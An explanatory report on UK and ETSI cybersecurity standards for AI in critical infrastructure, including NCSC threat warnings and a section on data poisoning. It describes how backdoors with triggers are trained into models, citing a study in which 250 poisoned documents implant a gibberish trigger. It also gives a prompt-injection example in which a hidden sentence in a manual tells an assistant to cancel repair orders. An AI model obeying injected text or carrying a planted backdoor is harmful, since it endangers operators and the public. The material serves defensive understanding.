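# UK cybersecurity standards for AI systems and the protection of critical infrastructure

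## AI systems, critical infrastructure and who sets the rules

Two sets of UK cyber security rules are relevant when a power company, a hospital or a railway starts to use artificial intelligence (AI). The first covers AI systems wherever they run. Its main texts are the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) (the Code) and EN 304 223, a technical standard that builds on the Code and was published by the European standards body ETSI in December 2025. The second set covers essential services, whatever technology they run on, and centres on the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations). A Bill before Parliament in late November 2026 would extend these regulations.

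The texts that deal with AI in detail are voluntary, but the 2018 regulations that bind operators of essential services contain no requirements specific to AI.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is a machine-learning model together with the data, software, interfaces and infrastructure that make it usable. In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a water company buys an assistant for the engineers who look after its pumps. The engineers upload photographs and vibration readings, and the model returns a list of pumps likely to fail. The assistant can also search suppliers' manuals and open or cancel repair orders.

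The model learned this from training data, which consisted of years of readings and photographs, each paired with a record of what happened to the pump. Training produced the model weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that make up the model and are stored in a file on a server. Engineers reach the model through an interface, which is either a screen or an API (a channel through which other programs send it requests). The document store and the repair-order system are its connected tools. Logs record the model's inputs and outputs and which tools it used.

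An AI model computes y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ the weights and y the output. Training searches for values of θ that make the average error on the training data small. An attacker can corrupt the training data to produce a bad θ, supply a bad x without changing θ, or steal θ.

| Attack | Where it enters | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Someone plants old records that label a failing bearing as healthy, and the model learns to pass it |
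| Adversarial input | Interface | Someone alters a vibration reading slightly, and the trained model classes a worn pump as sound |
| Prompt injection | Interface, or documents the model reads through its tools | A supplier's manual contains a hidden sentence instructing the model to cancel repair orders |
| Model theft | Weights file, or interface | An intruder copies the file, or a user sends enough queries to train an imitation on the answers |

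The harm from a successful injection depends heavily on which tools the assistant is connected to. If it can only write text, the injection could mislead an engineer, but if it can cancel repair orders, a pump could go unrepaired. The Code therefore includes a provision that Developers (who build the system) and System Operators (who deploy and run it, here the water company) give it only the permissions on other systems that its function requires.

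The company would find out from its logs that something had gone wrong. Logs can also become training data, because many developers improve a model with records of its use. In that case, anyone who can get text into the logs can influence the next version of the model. The UK government anticipated this risk and says developers must repeat their checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.

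### Why there is no line of code to patch

A classic flaw in ordinary software is a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database, so a visitor who types a database command can read other people's records. A programmer can fix this by rewriting the faulty line so that the database treats typed text as data rather than as a command, then releasing a patch. Anyone can then test that the fix works.

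The pump model's mistake about bearings is spread across many weights that nobody wrote by hand, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain it on cleaner data, but that may leave some of the bad behaviour in place or introduce errors elsewhere. Prompt injection is hard to fix for a related reason. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the supplier's manual as a single sequence of text, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them the way a repaired database query does. Developers can filter inputs, train the model to resist attacks, and limit what it can access. Each measure makes a successful attack less likely but not impossible.

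The Code warns that Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it requires a record of where public training data came from. It also accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls. A Developer who cannot resolve a threat must tell the System Operator, who must then tell the people using the system. Users will therefore get only a warning about some AI flaws, whereas one would expect a fix for an ordinary software flaw.

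However, AI systems also face conventional security risks. Copying a weights file off a badly secured server is an ordinary break-in, and access control is the right defence. Conventional security measures also suit the servers, accounts and APIs around the model, which are ordinary software with ordinary bugs. The UK government tells readers to treat the Code as an addendum to its code of practice for software, which seems right.

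### What counts as critical national infrastructure

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) means the assets and services whose loss would gravely harm the UK's essential services, economy or security. The government long listed thirteen CNI sectors: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. In September 2024 it gave data centres CNI status as well. Not every organisation in these sectors is critical. Closing a village surgery, for example, would not gravely harm the country's health services. The list also differs from the scope of the NIS Regulations, which cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure but not, for instance, food.

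Several of these sectors already use AI. The National Energy System Operator, which balances Great Britain's electricity supply, has used machine-learning forecasts of solar output from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. Stroke units in England use AI software to help doctors read brain scans. Central government uses AI for cyber defence. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments.

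In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that the spread of AI models through the UK's technology, and particularly its critical national infrastructure (CNI), "almost certainly" gave adversaries a larger attack surface, meaning more places to try to break in. The agency's 2026 review repeats this judgement, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, which lists airports, hospitals and power stations among the places affected.

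### Attacks with AI, and the NCSC's warning

Most of what the NCSC publishes about AI concerns attackers who use it as a tool against ordinary computers, such as a criminal who asks a language model to find security flaws in a hospital's booking system. The Code and EN 304 223 address attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tampering with the hospital's scan-reading model. They offer little protection against the first kind of attack, which may not involve any AI system belonging to the victim.

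AI-enabled attacks still increase the risk to infrastructure, and the NCSC's warnings about them have become steadily more specific. In its first assessment of the subject, in January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. On 3 November 2026 it published its annual review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, and a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. In the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC said the UK was facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

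The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on CNI will involve AI-powered malware by 2028. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The agency also expects China, Russia and other states to "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by then. British intelligence assessors share a probability scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 per cent or more.

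The NCSC is confident in its prediction, but even a single ransomware attack on one hospital trust, using malware that a model helped to write, would arguably fulfil it. O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reports the agency's view that AI will mostly make familiar techniques faster and let attackers use them more widely, and that few attackers will leave a whole operation to an autonomous system. The trade association techUK drew the same lesson from the incident data in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, which reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

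The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, because AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated flaws faster and at a scale that was previously out of reach. He had made a similar forecast in a June 2026 lecture at the defence think tank RUSI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* records the judgement that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale across CNI. "Likely" is weaker than "highly likely", but the June forecast also concerned something bigger than a single ransomware attack, so the difference in wording does not show that the agency had grown more worried between the two forecasts.

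The NCSC's warning rests on its judgement of future threats, some of it drawn from classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and not on a rising number of recorded incidents. Between September 2025 and August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 of them nationally significant. A year earlier it had rated 204 of 429 incidents that way, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Serious incidents therefore appear to have fallen sharply in the same year that the agency's warnings became stronger. Changes in reporting or classification could account for some of the fall, and a forecast about 2028 does not depend on last year's total.

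The evidence about who is attacking is firmer. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting CNI and its supporting ecosystem in the year before Horne's June lecture, and believed that about 75 per cent had links to states. In November Horne named China as the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure; Beijing, Moscow and Tehran have repeatedly denied such accusations, notes The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The annual review includes a case study of an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's security service. Had it worked, it could have cut power to 500,000 people. Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that the attackers needed AI.

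Among large organisations, 88 per cent of the year's incidents began in one of four familiar ways: an exploited public-facing application, phishing, a misused account or an exploited remote service. A water company could follow every provision of the Code and still be vulnerable to the attack that the NCSC expects if it left its remote-access software unpatched.

### Who does what

The NCSC is the UK's technical authority for cyber security. It writes guidance, assesses threats and helps victims of serious attacks. It also maintains the Cyber Assessment Framework, which many essential services use to assess their own defences. It is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone. In October 2026 the government announced that the NCSC would also run a new AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester.

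The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold, often before their developers release them. It has more than 100 technical specialists, and Narayan said in October 2026 that they were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI does not inspect water companies and has no legal power to stop a release. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, the October announcements gave AISI another £120 million and set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to monitor and respond to AI agents (systems that act through tools with little human direction) when they run out of control.

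The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a standards organisation with members from industry, government and research. It is not an EU agency, and British bodies take part in it. The government took the Code to ETSI because it wanted a baseline that developers outside the UK would also recognise.

Sector regulators enforce the NIS Regulations against infrastructure operators. They include Ofgem for energy, the Drinking Water Inspectorate for water and the Civil Aviation Authority for aviation. Operators in different sectors may therefore answer to different regulators for the same AI product.

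It is unclear which department is now responsible for the Code. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) produced it, but Narayan made his October 2026 statement on AI policy for the Cabinet Office. His list of the bodies planning the response to AI-agent incidents included the NCSC, AISI and a "Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport", but not DSIT. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* also names the culture department as the NCSC's partner in Cyber Shield, a five-year programme of automated national cyber defence. The most likely reading is that the Cabinet Office now leads on AI policy and the culture department has inherited at least part of DSIT's cyber work. Neither document assigns responsibility for the Code.

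### Guidance, code, standard and law

These bodies issue texts of very different force, and the wording does not always give the difference away.

| Kind of text | Example | Who issues it | If an operator ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Guidelines for Secure AI Development (2023) | NCSC, with 19 international partners endorsing it | No direct consequence |
| Voluntary code | The Code | UK government | No penalty, but the operator cannot claim to follow it |
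| Technical standard | EN 304 223 | ETSI | No penalty, unless a contract or a law requires conformity |
| Binding law | NIS Regulations | Ministers, under powers from Parliament | The regulator can order changes and impose fines |

The Code is voluntary, but its use of "shall" causes most of the confusion because it reads like law. Many provisions under the Code's 13 principles set out what Developers or System Operators "shall" do. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code" and "should" as a recommendation. An organisation that skips a "shall" provision fails to meet the Code but does not break the law by doing so.

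Voluntary codes and standards can still gain force through contracts and regulation. Under the Code, a System Operator that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should make sure that the provider also follows the Code, so one large customer can in effect impose it on many suppliers. The NIS Regulations require operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to the systems on which their service depends, including any AI systems. A regulator may well accept conformity with EN 304 223 as evidence that the measures are appropriate, though operators remain free to meet the duty in other ways.

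## What the UK Code of Practice and ETSI EN 304 223 require

British officials wrote the requirements that an operator must meet to claim conformity with EN 304 223. ETSI took them almost word for word from the Code, which grew out of advice the NCSC published in 2023.

### From guidelines to European standard

The NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of November 2023 give developers advice on secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They do not include a numbered list of requirements that a customer could use to check a developer's work.

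DSIT set out to supply one. From 15 May to 9 August 2024 it held a call for views on a two-part plan to publish a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. It received 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80 per cent of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the plan supported it, 11 per cent opposed it and 9 per cent did not know.

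That is good evidence of opinion among people who already cared about AI security; 44 per cent of the individuals who responded worked in cyber security or IT. It is much weaker evidence of opinion among the hospitals and water companies that would have to apply the Code, although some trade bodies answered on behalf of many members.

The draft had 12 principles, and 83 to 90 per cent of those who gave a view on each one supported it. DSIT rewrote many of the provisions, added a thirteenth principle on the end of a system's life, and published the Code on 31 January 2025. In April ETSI issued it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and 72 provisions grouped into five phases of the life cycle.

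ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), better known as EN 304 223, is a full European Standard (EN). It therefore needed the approval of national standards bodies, whereas an ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself. The national approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI published the standard that month. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

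### What changed between the Code and the EN

The requirements changed very little between the Code and EN 304 223. Both contain 72 provisions (51 main provisions and 21 sub-provisions), and ETSI did not change any "shall" to "should" or the reverse. It did renumber them all. For example, the Code's provision 2.6 on permissions became 5.1.2-6.

The important changes are in the definitions. Under the Code, a System Operator is an organisation responsible for embedding or deploying an AI system in its infrastructure. ETSI added responsibility for "its ongoing maintenance". If the water company in the earlier example installs its own pump assistant and pays a contractor to maintain it, the contractor is arguably outside the Code's definition but is clearly a System Operator under the EN. Infrastructure companies contract out a lot of maintenance, so the wider definition could cover a fair number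 of additional firms.

ETSI also linked the roles to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. A Developer can be a "provider" under that Act, and a System Operator can be a "deployer", or a provider if it changes the system. ETSI widened the definition of end-users from "UK consumers" to consumers anywhere. The EN matches its phases to the AI life cycle in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, and refers readers to a companion implementation guide (TR 104 128) and a companion specification for assessing conformity (TS 104 216).

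The editing was light and left traces in the EN, which still explains that the End-user role exists because "the voluntary Code" placed expectations on the other roles. Two new cross-references also appear to be swapped. One points to the infrastructure clause for provisions on open source, which that clause does not contain, and the other points to the supply-chain clause for details on securing data.

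The UK government promised in January 2025 to update the Code to match the eventual ETSI standard. The provisions of the two are nearly identical, so an organisation that meets the Code already meets the EN in substance, even without the update.

### Which systems and organisations are covered

ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that "generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. The water company's assistant fits this definition both when it predicts which pumps will fail and when it writes to an engineer. The Code and the EN explicitly cover deep neural networks, including generative AI.

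Neither text is meant for academics who build and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. A university team loses this exemption if its scan-reading model goes into use at a hospital. The exemption mentions only academics, so on a literal reading, a company's experimental model remains in scope even if the company never releases it.

Most of the duties fall on three roles:

- **Developers** create or adapt an AI model or system. A water company that buys a model and trains it further on its own pump records has adapted it, and so becomes a Developer.
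- **System Operators** deploy a system within their infrastructure or, under the EN, maintain it. The role includes firms that do this for others under contract, so one system can have several System Operators.
- **Data Custodians** control permissions to use data and look after its integrity. The water company would be the custodian of its pump records, while the supplier would be the custodian of whatever else it used for training.

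The draft had called this last role the "data controller", but DSIT replaced the term after respondents objected that it already has a meaning in data protection law. There are also End-users, here the engineers, and "affected entities", a category that DSIT added after the call for views. The definition of this category oddly covers people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by the AI system, which presumably means those affected indirectly, such as households whose water supply depends on the pumps.

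A firm that both builds and runs a system is a Developer and a System Operator, and has to meet the provisions for both. The Code is slightly unclear about this, because its definitions give such a firm both roles, but its table of typical cases lists an organisation creating AI for in-house use only as a likely Developer. ETSI dropped the table, and with it a useful exemption for vendors who merely resell models, whom the UK government had described there as unlikely to be in scope.

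When one firm is both Developer and System Operator, a check is lost. If the roles belong to separate firms, the Developer has to tell the System Operator about threats it cannot resolve, and the System Operator has its own reasons to test what it is buying. Inside a single firm, these become exchanges between departments. Using independent security testers is only recommended, so a company could build and run its own model, meet every "shall" requirement, and never have an outsider test it.

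### How the requirements are distributed

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

| Phase | Principle | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
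| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
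| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Forty of the 49 provisions belong to design and development. This split does not match how long an infrastructure system stays in each phase, since a pump model may spend a few months in development and ten years in use. However, the phase names are slightly misleading, because many "development" provisions, such as those on recovery plans and access control, continue to bind a System Operator for as long as the system runs.

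### Design: principles 1 to 4

**Principle 1**, on training, applies to all three roles. An organisation's cyber security training "shall include AI security content" tailored to staff members' jobs, and developers must learn secure coding for AI. News of threats "should be communicated through multiple channels", such as bulletins and newsletters. The draft set time limits for some of this, but DSIT removed them to avoid being too prescriptive.

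Under **Principle 2**, before committing to build a system, Developers and System Operators must document the problem it is meant to solve, the security risks it brings and how they will reduce those risks. They must also assess the risks of any external component, and Developers must keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. Data Custodians must ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. The main recommendation is that employees should be "encouraged to proactively report" risks.

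This principle also requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Nobody can currently guarantee that for a language model, and Principle 3 accepts that some risk will remain. An assessor would therefore have to read "withstand" as something like "make reasonable efforts to withstand", and assessors might easily disagree on what is reasonable.

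**Principle 3** requires Developers and System Operators to carry out threat modelling, which means working out systematically how someone could attack a system, and to revisit it whenever they change a setting. It should cover attacks specific to AI, and the provision lists data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). Prompt injection is not on the list and appears in the EN only in the introduction. Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded features, such as the ability to read images in a model used only for text.

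System Operators largely decide for themselves how far to reduce the risks they find. They shall apply controls after weighing various considerations, "including the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This is sensible for a retailer with a shopping chatbot, but a water company's risk tolerance reflects its own losses from an outage, and the harm to the public might be much greater. Where an outside firm is responsible for a risk, the System Operator "should attain assurance" that the firm can deal with it, but this is again only a recommendation.

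According to DSIT's response, officials upgraded the last provision under this principle, on continuous monitoring of infrastructure, to a "shall" after feedback. However, both the published Code and the EN use "should". The response also refers to a provision 7.5 that the Code does not contain, so officials were probably describing a slightly earlier draft.

**Principle 4** covers human oversight, and four of its five provisions are recommendations. Developers and System Operators should "incorporate and maintain capabilities to enable human oversight", and Developers should design systems so that people can easily assess the outputs they are responsible for. The one requirement is that an organisation relying on human oversight to control a risk "shall design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures" to make the oversight work.

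If the water company requires an engineer's approval before the assistant cancels any repair order, it has to build the approval step properly and check that it works. If the company lets the assistant cancel orders without approval, this provision does not apply, though Principles 2 and 3 still do. The wording is weak partly because some respondents misread the draft and others found it too burdensome.

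### Development: principles 5 to 9

**Principle 5** requires all three roles to keep an inventory of their AI assets, including how they connect, and to version-control them. They must also protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, which is one of the few duties that End-users share. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights could be confidential.

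System Operators "shall develop and tailor their disaster recovery plans" to attacks on AI systems. They "should ensure that a known good state can be restored", meaning a version of the system from before the attack. DSIT's draft required this, but the department downgraded it to a recommendation after feedback. The technical reason is reasonable, since a model that learns continuously may not have an obvious clean version to restore. But infrastructure operators need a recovery plan mainly to get back to a working system, so this downgrade probably matters most for them.

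**Principle 6**, which is closer to conventional security, requires Developers and System Operators to review who has access to models, data, APIs and training pipelines. Developers that offer an API to outsiders must apply controls against attacks through it, such as query limits. Developers must also keep development separate from live operation, and training data not based on public sources may exist only in the training and development environments.

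Both Developers and System Operators "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy", so that a researcher who finds a flaw knows whom to tell. They must also write, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. A further recommendation is that those who depend on a cloud company make sure that "their contractual agreements support compliance" with these requirements, since the provider may otherwise not have agreed to help during an incident.

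**Principle 7**, on the supply chain, contains no recommendations, but it still allows System Operators to use a poorly documented or poorly secured model. If they do, they "shall be able to justify their decision" in writing (for instance, because no other supplier exists), and they must carry out a risk assessment, apply mitigating controls and share the documentation with End-users. They must also tell End-users before they update a model.

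Any Developer or System Operator that plans to use a released model must also re-run the model's evaluations. Taken literally, this is demanding for a water company with no machine-learning staff. The government's own guide is less strict. In its chatbot example, the organisation may either consult the model provider's evaluations or create and run its own.

**Principle 8** applies almost entirely to Developers. They must keep an audit trail of the system's design and their plans for maintaining it, and they "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components that they pass to others. DSIT changed the hash provision from a recommendation to a requirement. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. The water company can compute the hash of the model it downloaded and compare it with the one the Developer published. A match shows that nobody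 changed the file on the way, but not that the Developer's training data was clean.

The existing duty to record where public training data came from comes with a recommendation that the record include at least the source and the date and time of collection. Developers "should ensure that they have an audit log of changes to system prompts", the standing instructions given to a model. Changing a system prompt can alter an assistant's behaviour as much as changing the model, so it is surprising that the log is optional. The general duty in Principle 2 to keep an audit trail that includes prompts may already cover some of these changes.

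**Principle 9** requires Developers to test everything they release "as part of a security assessment process" and System Operators to test before deployment, with the Developer's help. Both "should use independent security testers" with the relevant skills. Developers should also share their findings with System Operators and check whether a model's outputs would let someone reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data.

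The draft had more detailed provisions on testing, but some respondents objected that they were too prescriptive when there was no agreed international framework for red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). DSIT cut the provisions back, so the published text does not specify what a security test of an AI system must include.

### Deployment, maintenance and end of life: principles 10 to 13

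**Principle 10** applies mainly to System Operators. They must tell End-users "where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored", give them guidance on appropriate use and likely failures, and inform them of security updates. When the Developer is a separate company, it must give the System Operator the information needed to do this.

Under the Code, Developers and System Operators "should support End-users and Affected Entities" in limiting the damage from a cyber security incident. This is the only provision that mentions affected entities. If a corrupted pump model cut off a town's water, the Code would recommend, but not require, that they help the households. Laws and licence conditions may well require it.

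Under **Principle 11**, Developers "shall provide security updates and patches, where possible". Some flaws in AI models cannot be patched, so Developers must also have contingency plans for when they cannot provide a patch. System Operators must pass updates on to End-users.

Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. Retraining can change how a model behaves in unintended ways, so making this only a recommendation looks weak. However, Principle 7 requires both Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so a System Operator that took this requirement seriously would test the updated model anyway.

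**Principle 12** requires System Operators to log system and user actions ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse the logs ("should") for anomalies, security breaches and gradual changes in behaviour. A water company could therefore conform without reading its logs. Unread logs would still help investigators after an incident, but would not reveal one in progress. System Operators and Developers should also monitor performance over time and, where it would help with security, the model's internal states.

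**Principle 13** has two provisions, both requirements. A Developer or System Operator that decommissions a model must involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. A Developer or System Operator that transfers or shares ownership of a model or training data must also involve them and "securely dispose of these assets". The sensible reading of the second provision is that a company must delete any copies it has no further right or reason to keep, since a literal reading would require a company that shares a model to destroy it.

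### How the implementation guide applies a provision

Many of these provisions specify an outcome but not how to achieve it. DSIT therefore commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write a guide, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. For every provision, the guide names a risk and gives example measures for four scenarios: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud-detection system, a company selling access to its own large model, and a small organisation releasing an open model.

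Principle 1 requires all staff to keep up with the latest AI-related threats. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommends different measures for large and small organisations that run a chatbot. A large one should review its training material at least once a year and let staff register for notice of changes. A small one can keep a log of significant developments and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions. One such development is a new edition of the list of ten leading risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation.

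A national energy company might have a formal course with a yearly review and an alert service, while a charity with six employees might have a shared document and a slot in its monthly meeting. Both would meet the same "shall" requirement. The word "regularly" is similarly flexible in the guide, and can mean anything from continuously for a high-risk system to once a year for a low-risk one.

The guide also gives specific timescales. In one example, an organisation fixes critical flaws in third-party components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30 days. Another example recommends at least a month's notice before a model update. None of these figures appears in the Code, and Sotiropoulos says organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. A supplier that took three months to fix a serious flaw could still try to argue that it conformed, so a water company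 that wants the 48-hour limit would do better to write it into the contract.

Infrastructure operators will find only part of the guide directly useful. In one version of the chatbot scenario, a hospital's chatbot gives general health advice and books appointments. Another version is set in a local council. None of the four scenarios involves a model that controls physical equipment such as pumps or signals.

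### Objections and the government's replies

Many respondents wanted more detail in the draft Code. Of the 107 who answered the question of whether it gave enough, 45 per cent said yes, 32 per cent said no and 23 per cent did not know. DSIT described this as a majority in favour, but 45 per cent is only a plurality. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance.

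DSIT responded with the implementation guide. It declined to add sub-provisions to the Code, partly to avoid making the Code prescriptive, although the same response describes several new ones, including one on protecting model weights. There is a decent case for keeping detail out of the Code, because a fixed limit on queries per minute, for example, would suit few systems and soon be out of date. But the guide is optional, so it does not fully answer the objection. Terms such as "proportionate" and "where possible" still leave organisations to judge much of their own compliance.

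Critics objected that the Code would cost too much to follow. Of 65 organisations that answered a question about financial and other impacts, 62 per cent expected some impact and 15 per cent did not, but very few supplied figures. DSIT accepted that the requirements would bring costs but argued that a successful attack would do greater damage, and that some AI companies could use compliance to stand out from competitors. DSIT may be right, but it had no more figures than its critics, so the exchange provides little evidence of what the Code costs to follow.

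Some respondents agreed with DSIT that regulation would be burdensome, particularly for smaller companies, which is an argument for keeping the Code voluntary, not against having one. Respondents also worried about a shortage of people with the right skills. DSIT pointed to the guide, which it had designed for small and medium-sized firms, and to a study of the UK market that found a significant number of companies selling relevant AI security services, though the study does not show that a small firm could afford them.

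Some opponents of the plan thought a new standard was unnecessary, and some respondents found the number of separate government cyber security codes confusing. DSIT replied that it was also working with other standards bodies, and that it had chosen ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free, and it usually works quickly. ETSI went from the Code to a European Standard in less than a year. To address the confusion, DSIT promised only to coordinate its messages and explain its approach more clearly.

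Among the 11 per cent who opposed the plan, some wanted no new standard, while others thought the plan was too weak and wanted binding requirements immediately. Some respondents again called for binding rules when DSIT asked about its analysis of the alternatives, with which 20 per cent of 98 respondents disagreed. DSIT responded by citing the support for its plan. That support shows that the voluntary approach was popular with respondents, but not that organisations would follow a voluntary code.

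A few respondents suggested ways to give the Code more force without a new law, such as creating a certification scheme or using government procurement to promote it. DSIT said it was talking to the certification sector and working with colleagues on procurement, but it did not commit to either.

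## Data poisoning and tampered components

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that an AI system is trained on or retrieves, so that the system behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the finished model, because the Developer's training process builds the flaw into it. An attacker who can access a model file or the software that loads it can also tamper with that component after training.

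### Where bad data gets in

The water company's pump assistant draws on several kinds of data, and an attacker would need different access to corrupt each of them.

The developer first trained the assistant's language model on text it had copied from the public web (pretraining). Anyone who can publish a web page, or comment on one, can try to get text into that collection. The developer then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a much smaller set of example questions and answers, probably written by staff and contractors. To tamper with those examples, an attacker would have to infiltrate that group or break into its files.

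The part of the assistant that predicts failures was trained on the company's archive of vibration readings and repair records. Outsiders cannot add to this archive, so an attacker would need write access or a way to interfere with the sensors that feed it. A few hundred false records marking failing bearings as healthy could pass for ordinary mistakes. User feedback may be easier to corrupt. If engineers can mark a warning as a false alarm, and the company retrains the model on those marks, anyone with an engineer's login can gradually train it to stop flagging a fault.

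The assistant also looks things up in a store of suppliers' manuals, which engineers call a retrieval database. A false bearing tolerance in a manual produces wrong answers as soon as someone uploads it, without any training. It is also easier to undo, because the wrong answers should stop once someone deletes the manual. (Hidden instructions in such documents are a different attack, prompt injection.)

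### How training turns bad data into a backdoor

During training, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The simplest form of the rule is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the average error on the batch, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The rule does not distinguish true records from false ones. If a planted record pairs the vibration of a failing bearing with the label "healthy", the update moves the weights towards classifying that vibration as "healthy".

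Random errors in training data pull a model's weights in conflicting directions, so they tend to make the model slightly worse in general. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues note that modern networks tolerate large amounts of random noise, but that a tiny amount of deliberately chosen data can cause targeted mistakes.

A backdoor is a targeted mistake that depends on a trigger. Suppose every planted record at the water company contains the same unusual code in the sensor-name field. Because the code never appears in clean records, the model can learn that it means "healthy" and still learn to recognise failing bearings in records without it. The output f(x; θ) stays correct for an ordinary input x, but adding the trigger t to the input changes the output to whatever the attacker chose.

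An ordinary accuracy test reveals general degradation because the model gets more answers wrong, but a backdoored model can score normally because the test data does not contain the trigger.

### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On this assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they generally train on more data. Researchers from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data.

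The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

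The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and write normally otherwise. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. Gibberish has very high perplexity, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

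The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the attack had required the same share of poisoned text that worked on the smallest model.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
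| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
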